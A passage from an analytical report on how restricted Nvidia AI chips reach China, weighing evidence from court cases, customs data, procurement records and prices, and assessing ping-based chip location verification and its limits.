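Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility once they resell the servers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. US law gives Nvidia only a weak reason to look further, because its liability depends on what it knew. If it searched and found chips missing, it would lose a customer and could produce evidence against itself.

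Nvidia's staffing fits these incentives. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia says it blocked sales to the company. Nvidia and Supermicro often leave site inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026).

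BIS is short of staff and money and can do little inside China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that confirming who uses a chip there is nearly impossible even after a legal export, because the owner can move it or give others access without the exporter's knowledge. Smuggled chips are even harder to check, because they have no declared Chinese address to visit. Company accounts may not help either, since industry sources told Reuters that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

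Chinese sellers talk about their stock, but they may exaggerate it, and nobody audits them. Grunewald and Fist cite a start-up founder who guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Their own search of online listings implies a similar stock, but neither figure comes from a count.

Court cases provide better evidence, but they arrive late. Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the alleged scheme behind the Tampa property company began in 2023 and that prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. In the Earthmade case, the servers allegedly left in 2023 and 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. Taiwanese prosecutors were faster, bringing charges five months after the last shipment. If the US delays continued, much of the smuggling in 2026 would not appear in US court records until 2028.

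### Customs data

Researchers can look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Suppose a company ships a Taiwanese-made server to Malaysia, and someone then sends it to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists exports by destination, while China records an import from Taiwan because it lists imports by origin. If many servers take this route, China's figure for servers from Taiwan will be much larger than Taiwan's figure for servers to China. Nanos and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, found China's figure was 75 times larger.

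That ratio does not measure smuggling, because ordinary servers share a customs code with AI servers, and a legal shipment of ordinary servers through Malaysia would widen the gap in the same way. Prices are more informative because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis found that this average rose sharply in 2026.

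However, some expensive servers now enter China legally. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have arrived under the licences available since December 2025. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, they would be worth about $2 billion. Even if all of them came through Southeast Asia, they would account for less than a fifth of the $11 billion or more that SemiAnalysis finds suspicious. The customs evidence for large-scale smuggling in 2026 therefore seems fairly strong, though it is of little use for estimating smuggling in 2024 and 2025, the years Epoch AI's model covers.

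Customs data can also miss smuggling altogether. Smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist, and goods declared that way never appear under the code for servers.

C4ADS used individual shipment records that name the chips. These records are strong evidence about each shipment, but they cover only exporters who wrote the chip model on the paperwork. This helps explain why its 50 shipments totaled only $13.4 million, while SemiAnalysis, which infers the contents of shipments from prices, estimates a figure hundreds of times larger for a single year.

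SemiAnalysis also compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centres outside China, and consistently finds a surplus. Some of the surplus could be in warehouses or unreported data centres. Outsiders cannot easily check how much, because the firm sells the underlying data to subscribers.

### Chinese tenders and company filings

Public universities and institutes in China publish records of many of their purchases. In these records, C4ADS found 56 restricted chips bought between July 2025 and January 2026. They cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In an earlier project with the New York Times, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers that were already on the US Entity List.

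Published purchase records can show that a particular institution sought or obtained restricted chips, but they are poor evidence of the total, because private technology companies, which probably buy far more, do not have to publish tenders. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, responding to the New York Times findings, said the quantities in the documents were minuscule because advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips. He is right about the quantities, but C4ADS did not present them as a total, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents named.

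Broader searches find much more. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed over 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth a combined $3.2 billion that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips. But this sum includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only plans. Some projects also specify the H800 or H200, which Chinese buyers could obtain legally at certain times.

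Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted chips. Bloomberg's sources say US officials now believe smugglers have brought in more than that, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The officials' evidence is not public.

Filings by lenders and lessors can reveal private users too. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, a drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a search of university tenders would have missed these servers.

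### Grey-market prices

An eight-chip B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and sold for about $1 million in China in 2026, according to Reuters. The Chinese price is believable because the $450,000 difference is large enough to include the profit of roughly $287,000 per server that Taiwanese prosecutors allege.

The premium shows that Chinese buyers want more of these servers than they can get and that the controls raise their costs, but not how many they buy. Reuters attributes the increase to both tighter enforcement, which would reduce the number of servers smuggled, and growing demand for computing power, which would raise it. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack. A rack can hold several servers, so this price may not be comparable with the earlier one.

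### Exposed monitoring tools

Data-centre operators use an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter to monitor their GPUs. Some leave it open to the internet, so anyone who connects can read each GPU's model name and unique identifier. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported the results of its search for these open connections.

Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 B300s, on internet addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Of the total, 374 belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and about 86% of those were in groups of eight, as in an AI server. The total also includes 1,156 RTX 4090 graphics cards, which the US has restricted only since 2023, and 160 cards of a version made for the Chinese market, so it is not a count of smuggled chips.

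Lava cautioned that the location of an internet address "is not definitive", because a relay server can make a machine in another country appear to be in China. It also said that its finding does not prove an export-control breach. In *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, Liu linked the B300s to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava's post does not name. A carrier's network also serves its customers, so the link does not show that China Telecom owns the chips.

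The sample cannot be scaled up into a national total either, because it covers only operators who left the tool exposed, which careful smugglers would not do. Lava found just over 12,000 GPUs worldwide, almost 40% of them at Chinese addresses, although Epoch AI's figures imply that China has only about 9% of the world's AI computing power.

The finding would be more useful as a lead for investigators. If Nvidia can match the 32 identifiers to its sales records, it could learn who first bought those B300s.

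### Nvidia's claim

Nvidia used to deny that its chips were being diverted. Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and in November 2025 that Nvidia had tested data centres around the world and found no diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. By 3 December 2026 he was telling senators that he believed smuggling was happening, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang (2026) added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop it alone.

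In early October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae (2026). Later that month, in response to the Lava report, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling was "a nonfactor".

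The claim that smuggling is negligible has a reasonable argument behind it. Estimates larger than the amounts documented in court cases depend on guesses about what investigators missed. China also makes its own AI chips, and Nvidia says Huawei's progress means that Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle. Nvidia does not repair or support smuggled systems, and Huang argues that they cannot run at the scale of modern AI without that support, according to The Next Web (2026). Smuggled chips may also be spread among many owners, which would make them less useful for training a large model than the same number in one place.

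None of the published totals adjusts for the last point, so it deserves some weight. The arguments about Huawei and technical support are harder to reconcile with the prices. Buyers who pay almost twice the US price for a server without support evidently think that it will work and that it is worth more than the domestic alternatives.

Nvidia's figure of half of one percent is hard to interpret because its statement, as The Vanguard USA quotes it, does not specify what the figure is a share of. A Russian-language news report, *Контрабанда пробила запреты США* (2026), interprets it as a share of the installed base, meaning the hardware already in use, but quotes nothing from Nvidia to confirm this.

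The Supermicro case, by far the largest to reach court, can be used to test the possible meanings of "negligible". Epoch AI estimates that all $2.5 billion worth of servers amount to about 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors give a firm figure for $510 million worth, which would be about 29,000 H100e if the mix of chips was the same. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that the world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had roughly 2 million.

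| Possible meaning of the percentage | Half of one percent, in H100e | Supermicro, $510 million | Supermicro, $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | 110,000 | 0.13% | 0.64% |
| Share of China's AI computing power | 10,000 | 1.4% | 7% |

Nvidia's figure is therefore plausible as a share of world supply, especially if it counts only the servers that prosecutors firmly say reached China. It looks wrong as a share of China's computing power. Even the smaller Supermicro figure would be almost three times too high to fit Nvidia's figure, unless China's total had nearly tripled by October 2026 or Nvidia left out the Supermicro case.

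If Nvidia did mean world supply, the number is little help in judging whether smuggling matters to China. China has a small part of the world's AI computing power, so a small fraction of world supply can make a large difference there. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, smuggled chips would still be about 18% of China's total. Grunewald and Fist estimated a lower share for 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

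The choice of comparison matters just as much for a single company. The front company in the Supermicro case accounted for one in every 20 dollars of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

### Court cases are not a count of smuggling

A second weakness of Nvidia's statement is that it covers only diversion found in court cases. The US Justice Department has brought roughly six such cases, GZERO Media reports. These cases include only smuggling that investigators discovered and could bring to court, so total smuggling must be at least as large as whatever part of the allegations is true, and how much larger depends on how much investigators missed.

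Nvidia's own inspections do not fill the gap. In December 2025 Nvidia said its visits to Megaspeed had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned* (2025). Yet Grunewald notes that Nvidia's audit around that time failed to find about 50,000 of them, and that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia had reported visiting said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Huang has since told senators that Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The blocked inspections make this lack of proof weaker evidence that Megaspeed did not smuggle chips.

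Drug trade researchers have the same difficulty with seizures. They can estimate total trafficking by dividing the amount seized by an assumed interception rate, much as Epoch AI divides known chip-smuggling cases by a detection rate, but a rise in seizures can mean either more trafficking or better policing. They therefore also use evidence that does not depend on the police, such as satellite surveys of coca fields and drug residues in sewage.

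Chips should be easier to count than drugs because only a few companies make them, each chip has a unique identifier, and chips stay in use for years.

### What data would narrow the range most

The quickest way to improve estimates of smuggling would be for Nvidia to publish its count of Megaspeed's chips, with the number at each site and the date of each visit. Megaspeed's missing chips make up almost 40% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known cases, and the model relies on a guess about how many of them went to China. The Supermicro trial may also show how many of the servers in that case reached China.

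Even with better figures for known cases, the detection rate would still be a guess, and Epoch AI identifies it as the biggest source of uncertainty on the diversion side of its model. A random audit would probably narrow the range most. Inspectors would pick orders at random from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, then try to find every chip in those orders, in person or with location checks. They would need to read the identifier from each working chip, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with dummies and stickers.

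Even a modest sample would help. If inspectors looked for 1,000 independently chosen chips and could not find 100 of them, the missing share would be about 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The real margin would be wider because chips from the same order tend to disappear together. Some of the missing chips would also be in storage, scrapped or in a country other than China, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on smuggling from the audited sales than to an estimate of it.

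The audit would also need an up-to-date list of owners. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Without this list, inspectors would have to start from the first buyer and could mistake a legally resold chip for a missing one.

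## How a chip's location is checked over the internet, and what the check misses

A random audit needs a way to find chips without sending an inspector to every data centre. The main candidate is ping-based location verification. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

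In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne argued for using this method on AI chips. Researchers had already developed similar methods for checking where cloud companies store data, according to a separate, undated proposal with the same title. That proposal divides the process into seven steps, from setting up the landmarks to repeating the measurements.

### The timed message

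A single check works like this:

1. The landmark picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The main processor of the server that holds the chip receives the number and passes it on, because most AI chips cannot run a network connection themselves.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the main processor sends the signed number back.
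4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and works out how far away the chip could be.

The number must be new each time, or someone could record one answer and replay it. The signature shows that the reply came from one particular chip, not from another computer closer to the landmark. For the same reason, the main processor must not have a copy of the key.

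Engineers call this proof of identity attestation, and Nvidia's recent chips can already provide it. Nvidia offers it to companies that process confidential data on rented hardware and want to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. In an H100, attestation starts from a component on the silicon die and produces a signed report on the chip's state, according to ACM Queue. A location check also times this process.

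*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a secure processor attached to the chip, rather than the landmark, does the timing. The chip could then certify that it is in a permitted area without revealing even its approximate location.

### What the reply time proves

The landmark turns the reply time into a limit on distance with one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

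Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a reply arrives 5 ms after the message is sent, the signal has travelled at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 km. That distance includes the trip to the chip and back, so the chip is at most 500 km away.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explained the method using Malaysia as an example. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 ms. Leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, the nearest part of China is Hainan, about 1,850 km away. The chip cannot be in China because a signal could not travel that far and back in 5 ms.

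The 500 km limit is based on the speed of signals in ordinary fibre, and some connections are faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, so the chip must be within 750 km of Kuala Lumpur whatever the connection. China is still more than 1,000 km outside that circle.

Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A 5 ms reply to a landmark in Hanoi would put the chip within 500 km, an area that includes Nanning, the capital of the Chinese region of Guangxi. The reply would have to arrive in less than 1.4 ms to rule out China, or 0.9 ms if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

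The same calculation for other cities in the region, using approximate straight-line distances, shows how much the margin varies:

| Landmark in | Distance to nearest Chinese territory | Reply time needed to rule out China, fibre limit | Reply time needed, vacuum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | under 19.5 ms | under 13 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,850 km | under 18.5 ms | under 12.3 ms |
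| Bangkok | 830 km | under 8.3 ms | under 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | under 1.7 ms | under 1.1 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | under 1.4 ms | under 0.9 ms |

These times must also allow for cable detours, router delays and the time the chip needs to sign the number. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius under the fibre limit. There is room for these delays in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which feature in most of the large alleged smuggling cases, but very little in northern Vietnam and Taiwan.

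Moving the landmark would not solve the problem in Hanoi, because a landmark further south would be further from the border but also further from the chip by at least as much. So wherever the landmark is, a chip in Hanoi has at most about 1.4 ms to spare for signing, routers and detours.

### Clearing a chip is easier than locating it

One fast reply to a suitably placed landmark is enough to prove that a chip is not in China. Finding out where the chip is takes several landmarks. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. IAPS considers the first kind of check nearly ready for use, while the second still has several unsolved difficulties.

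The circles are usually too big, because real signals travel more slowly than the physical limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance among the main technical problems. The seven-step proposal would calibrate this conversion by having the landmarks ping one another. The distances between landmarks are known, so the operators can see how far signals usually get in a given time and set a limit that about 95% of the observations fall within. Each landmark would ping the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal down.

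Calibration makes the circles smaller but less certain to contain the chip. A chip with an unusually fast connection can be outside its calibrated circle, though never outside the circle set by the vacuum speed of light. It would make sense to use the calibrated estimate to decide which chips to investigate further, and the physical limit to decide which chips can be ruled out.

A slow reply proves almost nothing about where a chip is. A chip in Shanghai could take 80 ms to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, and so could a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that an owner can always add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it cannot prove that a chip is inside China if all the landmarks are outside.

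The owner can also move the chip the day after it passes, so the landmark has to repeat the check. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents all its chips to a Chinese company would pass every time.

### Measured accuracy

Most published figures for the typical error fall between 30 and 100 km. Kohls and colleagues (2022), whose work the seven-step proposal cites, achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues got similar precision in the United States with 450. Supporters of the Chip Security Act quote similar figures. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km), and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles (80 km).

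*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces a report by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on location checks. CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that precision, a check cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

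FAI concludes that a median error of 60 miles gives "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is too strong as a general claim, because half of all errors are larger than the median, and even a 60-mile error is enough to confuse Singapore with Malaysia. An error of that size hardly matters when checking whether a chip in Kuala Lumpur is in China, but it matters a great deal for a chip in Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, so results from there may not carry over to Southeast Asia. IAPS gives a much wider range for timing methods, from about 10 km to 1,000 km depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

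Alpay and Alpay made some of the few measurements on actual AI chips. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and timed signals to them from public measurement devices around the world. In one test, 168 devices placed a B200 within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, so by the fibre formula the chip was at most 79 km from that device. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

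Results were much worse where landmarks were sparse. For an older V100 chip, the nearest reliable device could only show that the chip was within 298 km of that device, and the measurements placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site. In another test, on a machine in Bulgaria, the tightest single distance limit was 3,168 km, which was enough to rule out Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik.

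In these tests, the researchers compared the result with the location the provider claimed, which they did not confirm in person. They also timed signals to the machine that held the chip, without the chip's own cryptographic signature. But the tests show clearly that accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. They also show why someone has to verify the landmarks' locations. One device in the B200 test reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location, and the researchers had to discard it.

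### The H100 prototype

By July 2025 a small team of data-centre security specialists had used existing software to build a ping-based check that worked on an H100. FAI quotes them as saying that the work took a few weeks and needed only "generalist software engineers". Transformer reports that the landmarks ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that they would not need specially built facilities.

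The prototype shows that an H100 can sign a timed message. It is weaker evidence that a full system would work, because the published accounts do not give a measured accuracy and the demonstration used a co-operative machine, so it did not test whether an owner could cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rated the method's feasibility as high, but expected it to take two to four years and called it "relatively low precision".

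Nvidia then developed its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is far more precise, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. But GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls, so operators would have to install antennas. More seriously, a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and cheap equipment can imitate the satellite signals. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives the same two reasons for preferring timing.

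Internet addresses are unsuitable for a similar reason. They show only the location a network reports for a machine, which was also a weakness of the Lava search. IAPS thinks such methods are probably secure enough to use on companies that are very worried about getting caught, but not on anyone with a real incentive to cheat.

Satellite positioning could still help near borders. Europe's Galileo system now offers signals with a form of authentication that makes them harder to fake. The seven-step proposal suggests using these signals alongside timing at sites where a few dozen kilometres could change the result. The Hanoi data centre would be an obvious candidate if its owner agreed to install an antenna.

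### Chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off

A chip can respond to a landmark only if it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald regard the period between export and installation as a significant gap, and most of the known schemes diverted their chips during that period. If the Supermicro servers went to China as prosecutors allege, a ping would not have detected them on the way, because nobody had switched them on.

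The gap matters less because the buyer eventually has to account for the chips. If the seller knows which chips it delivered and when they should be running, a server that never answers is a reason to inspect. The alleged Supermicro dummies would not have helped the conspirators pass this check, because a replica cannot sign a response, even if it has a genuine serial number on the outside.

Still, some chips fail to reply for innocent reasons. A buyer may be waiting for a building to be finished, keeping spares, or replacing broken hardware. The Megaspeed case is ambiguous in the same way, but a record of replies would at least have shown which of the missing chips had ever run outside China and when each one last replied.

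Like a random audit, this check depends on an up-to-date list of owners. The seven-step proposal would require owners to report when they retire or resell a chip. Without those reports, a growing number of legally retired chips would look the same as smuggled ones.

### Sites without internet

Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and industry groups cited this in objecting to the Chip Security Act. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill allows other ways to comply, including on-site audits, inventories, and certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips.

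The alternatives also have weaknesses. Certificates depend on the honesty of the company that signs them. Avellar and Grunewald describe video inspections, in which an auditor watches fixed cameras or directs an employee carrying a camera through the building. These are cheaper than a visit, but software can now generate a convincing fake video feed in real time. The auditor would therefore make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

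Another proposal is to recall chips at random. BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. A small number of recalls should therefore be manageable. Staff would have to test the chips, since someone could put the requested serial number on a different chip.

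A cryptographic check can also make an ordinary inspection more reliable. An inspector could connect equipment to the site's internal network, switch on a sample of chips and ask each one to sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this as confirmation after checking the serial numbers, which can be forged. It takes longer than reading labels, but it would expose dummies like those in the Supermicro case.

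### Older chips

Nvidia's current software does not cover all the chips that smugglers have sold. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But it offers cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Without attestation, it is much less certain that the reply to the landmark came from the right chip.

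For Hopper chips, the gap seems to be more in Nvidia's product than in the hardware. The H100 can produce a signed report, and the 2025 prototype used one for this purpose. The A100, from the still older Ampere generation, is a harder case. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was looking at options for Ampere, TRT World reports.

This matters because older chips make up a good part of the known smuggling, including in the Hao Global and Florida cases. The gap should shrink as smugglers switch to Blackwell chips.

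FAI argues that a software update could in principle locate chips that Nvidia has already exported. But Nvidia's tool is software that the customer has to install, and the owner of a smuggled chip in China has strong reasons not to install it. An update would therefore mainly narrow the search for smuggled chips by ruling out the chips that respond.

### Stolen keys

The method relies on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key into another device, that device could sit in a permitted country and answer for a chip in China. The signature would be valid and the timing would look right.

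Copying a key would be difficult. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. But a smuggler has physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

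Each chip has its own key, so an attacker who extracted keys physically would have to repeat the work for every chip. A single B300 server has eight chips, and the Keelung prosecutors' case involves 130 servers. The greater danger would be a design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that stronger physical protection would make location checks much more trustworthy, but manufacturers can add it only to future chips.

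### Identifying chips by their physical fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its small manufacturing differences. Two H200s have the same design, but their circuits run at slightly different speeds. A program can measure these differences and use them as a fingerprint, so the chip doesn't need a stored key that a thief could copy.

Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed over many rounds. This order differs from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The program also takes a random number, called a seed, that changes which parts of the chip take part and how long they wait. Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for a large number of seeds. A landmark would later send one of those seeds and compare the chip's answer with the record. It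 would use each seed only once, because otherwise the chip's owner could save a correct answer and reuse it.

The researchers tested this on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every 10 runs as the record and the other two as tests. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right chip in 98.8% of tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used the better match of two runs, the figure rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a further test on eight chips with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

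This is a promising result for such a simple program, but the sample is small. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 wrong identifications in every 100,000 single-run checks, and the interval for the two-run method still allows for 1,500. Tee and Happel say they have not established whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, changes temperature or is moved between sites. They also have not ruled out that someone could imitate a chip well enough to produce its answers.

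Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and limiting a chip's distance to the nearest 100 km requires knowing the reply time to within 1 ms, so the program's running time would have to be predictable to about one part in 2,900. A chip that finished 1% sooner than expected would reply 29 ms early and appear 2,900 km closer than it is, which would eliminate the margin even in Kuala Lumpur. The paper lists unpredictable or shortened running times as a risk. Until someone solves this, a fingerprint looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for measuring its distance.

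Alpay and Alpay also developed a fingerprint based on how long each part of a chip takes to reach different areas of memory. The fingerprint barely changed on one chip during six hours of heavy use. Their program told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A location check needs to tell apart chips of the same model, which is harder, so Tee and Happel's lower success rate is more informative.

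Quantum physics may eventually make it possible to check a device's location without secret keys. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an experiment that confirmed the position of a device between two stations 195 metres apart (Help Net Security, *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows*, 2026). It used pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. Nobody can copy a photon's quantum state without disturbing it, so an impostor elsewhere cannot share the information with an accomplice and still pass the check. A NIST physicist who worked on the study expects practical use to be more than a decade away, so the technique cannot help against smuggling now.

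### Network faults that look like evasion

A chip that is where its owner says it is can still fail a check because of a broken cable, a congested link or a strict firewall. In countries with less developed networks, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic through another country and back, which makes a chip look much further away than it is. Changing providers can affect the results in the same way as moving the chip. An owner who deliberately slowed the replies would produce results much like those caused by these faults.

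Repeating the check removes many false alarms. If a chip in its declared location had an independent 1% chance of failing each check, it would fail three in a row only once in a million. Real failures are not independent, because traffic that takes a longer route today will probably take it again tomorrow. The seven-step proposal therefore calls for spreading the measurements over hours or days, then examining the signals' path and asking the internet provider about anything odd. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also says that such network evidence can support a location estimate but is not enough by itself.

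AI Frontiers suggests also treating very slow replies as a red flag. If every landmark gets an answer so late that the chip could be anywhere in the world, the check hasn't confirmed that the chip is where it should be. Treating this as a red flag seems right as long as it leads to questions and not to an accusation, since either a faulty network or a dishonest owner could cause the delay.

Landmarks can also fail, and someone who took control of one could falsify its timings. Sheng and colleagues designed their method to stay accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are unreliable, by comparing the results of many. This protection is weakest where only one landmark is close enough to give a useful measurement, so the places with the smallest margins need several landmarks nearby.

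### The case that tracking is infeasible

Soon after the Chip Security Act reached Congress, Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, that the Act could not work. He wrote that real-time tracking "is simply not feasible at scale", because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque networks of data centres. Making sense of their locations would take vast infrastructure and international co-operation. He also warned that tracking features would create new security weaknesses, that owners could disable the pings or send them through proxies, and that the burden would fall on honest companies.

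The claim about scale has not held up well. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google was already tracking the location of the AI chips in its own data centres when Foster was preparing his bill in 2025. The H100 prototype appeared within two months of Hoefer's article. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and in November 2026 Foster said that Nvidia had told him privately that it can locate its AI chips, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*. Verification also seems to need little infrastructure. AI Frontiers cites research that found good worldwide accuracy with fewer than 500 landmarks.

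These examples mostly involve owners who want the system to work. Google has no reason to falsify the locations of its own chips, and Nvidia's coverage figure does not show how many of those chips have passed a location check. The examples show that tracking at scale is technically possible, but they provide little evidence of how well it works against smugglers.

Hoefer is right that location means little without context. In his example, a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and timing measurements cannot show which. This is a strong objection to using location checks to control who has access to computing power, but a weaker objection to using them against smuggling, because a GPU that stays in Singapore does not count as smuggled, whoever rents it.

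His security worry applies more to some designs than others. A hidden radio beacon or GPS unit would be new equipment that an attacker could exploit. A ping-based check uses the attestation and network links that the server already has, and gives no access to the customer's data. But it adds software that has to communicate with the outside world, and a database of replies would be sensitive even if it recorded only approximate locations. The design in which the chip certifies only that it is in a permitted area would reduce the risk from the database.

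Routing messages through a proxy makes a chip look further away, not closer, unless someone has also stolen the chip's key, because the messages still have to reach the chip and return. Hoefer's point that owners can disable the check is much harder to answer. An owner in China can block the messages or not install the software, however accurate the check is. The seller would see only that the chip had stopped responding, or had never started, and would still have to find out why.

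## What US law and Nvidia would require, and what it would cost

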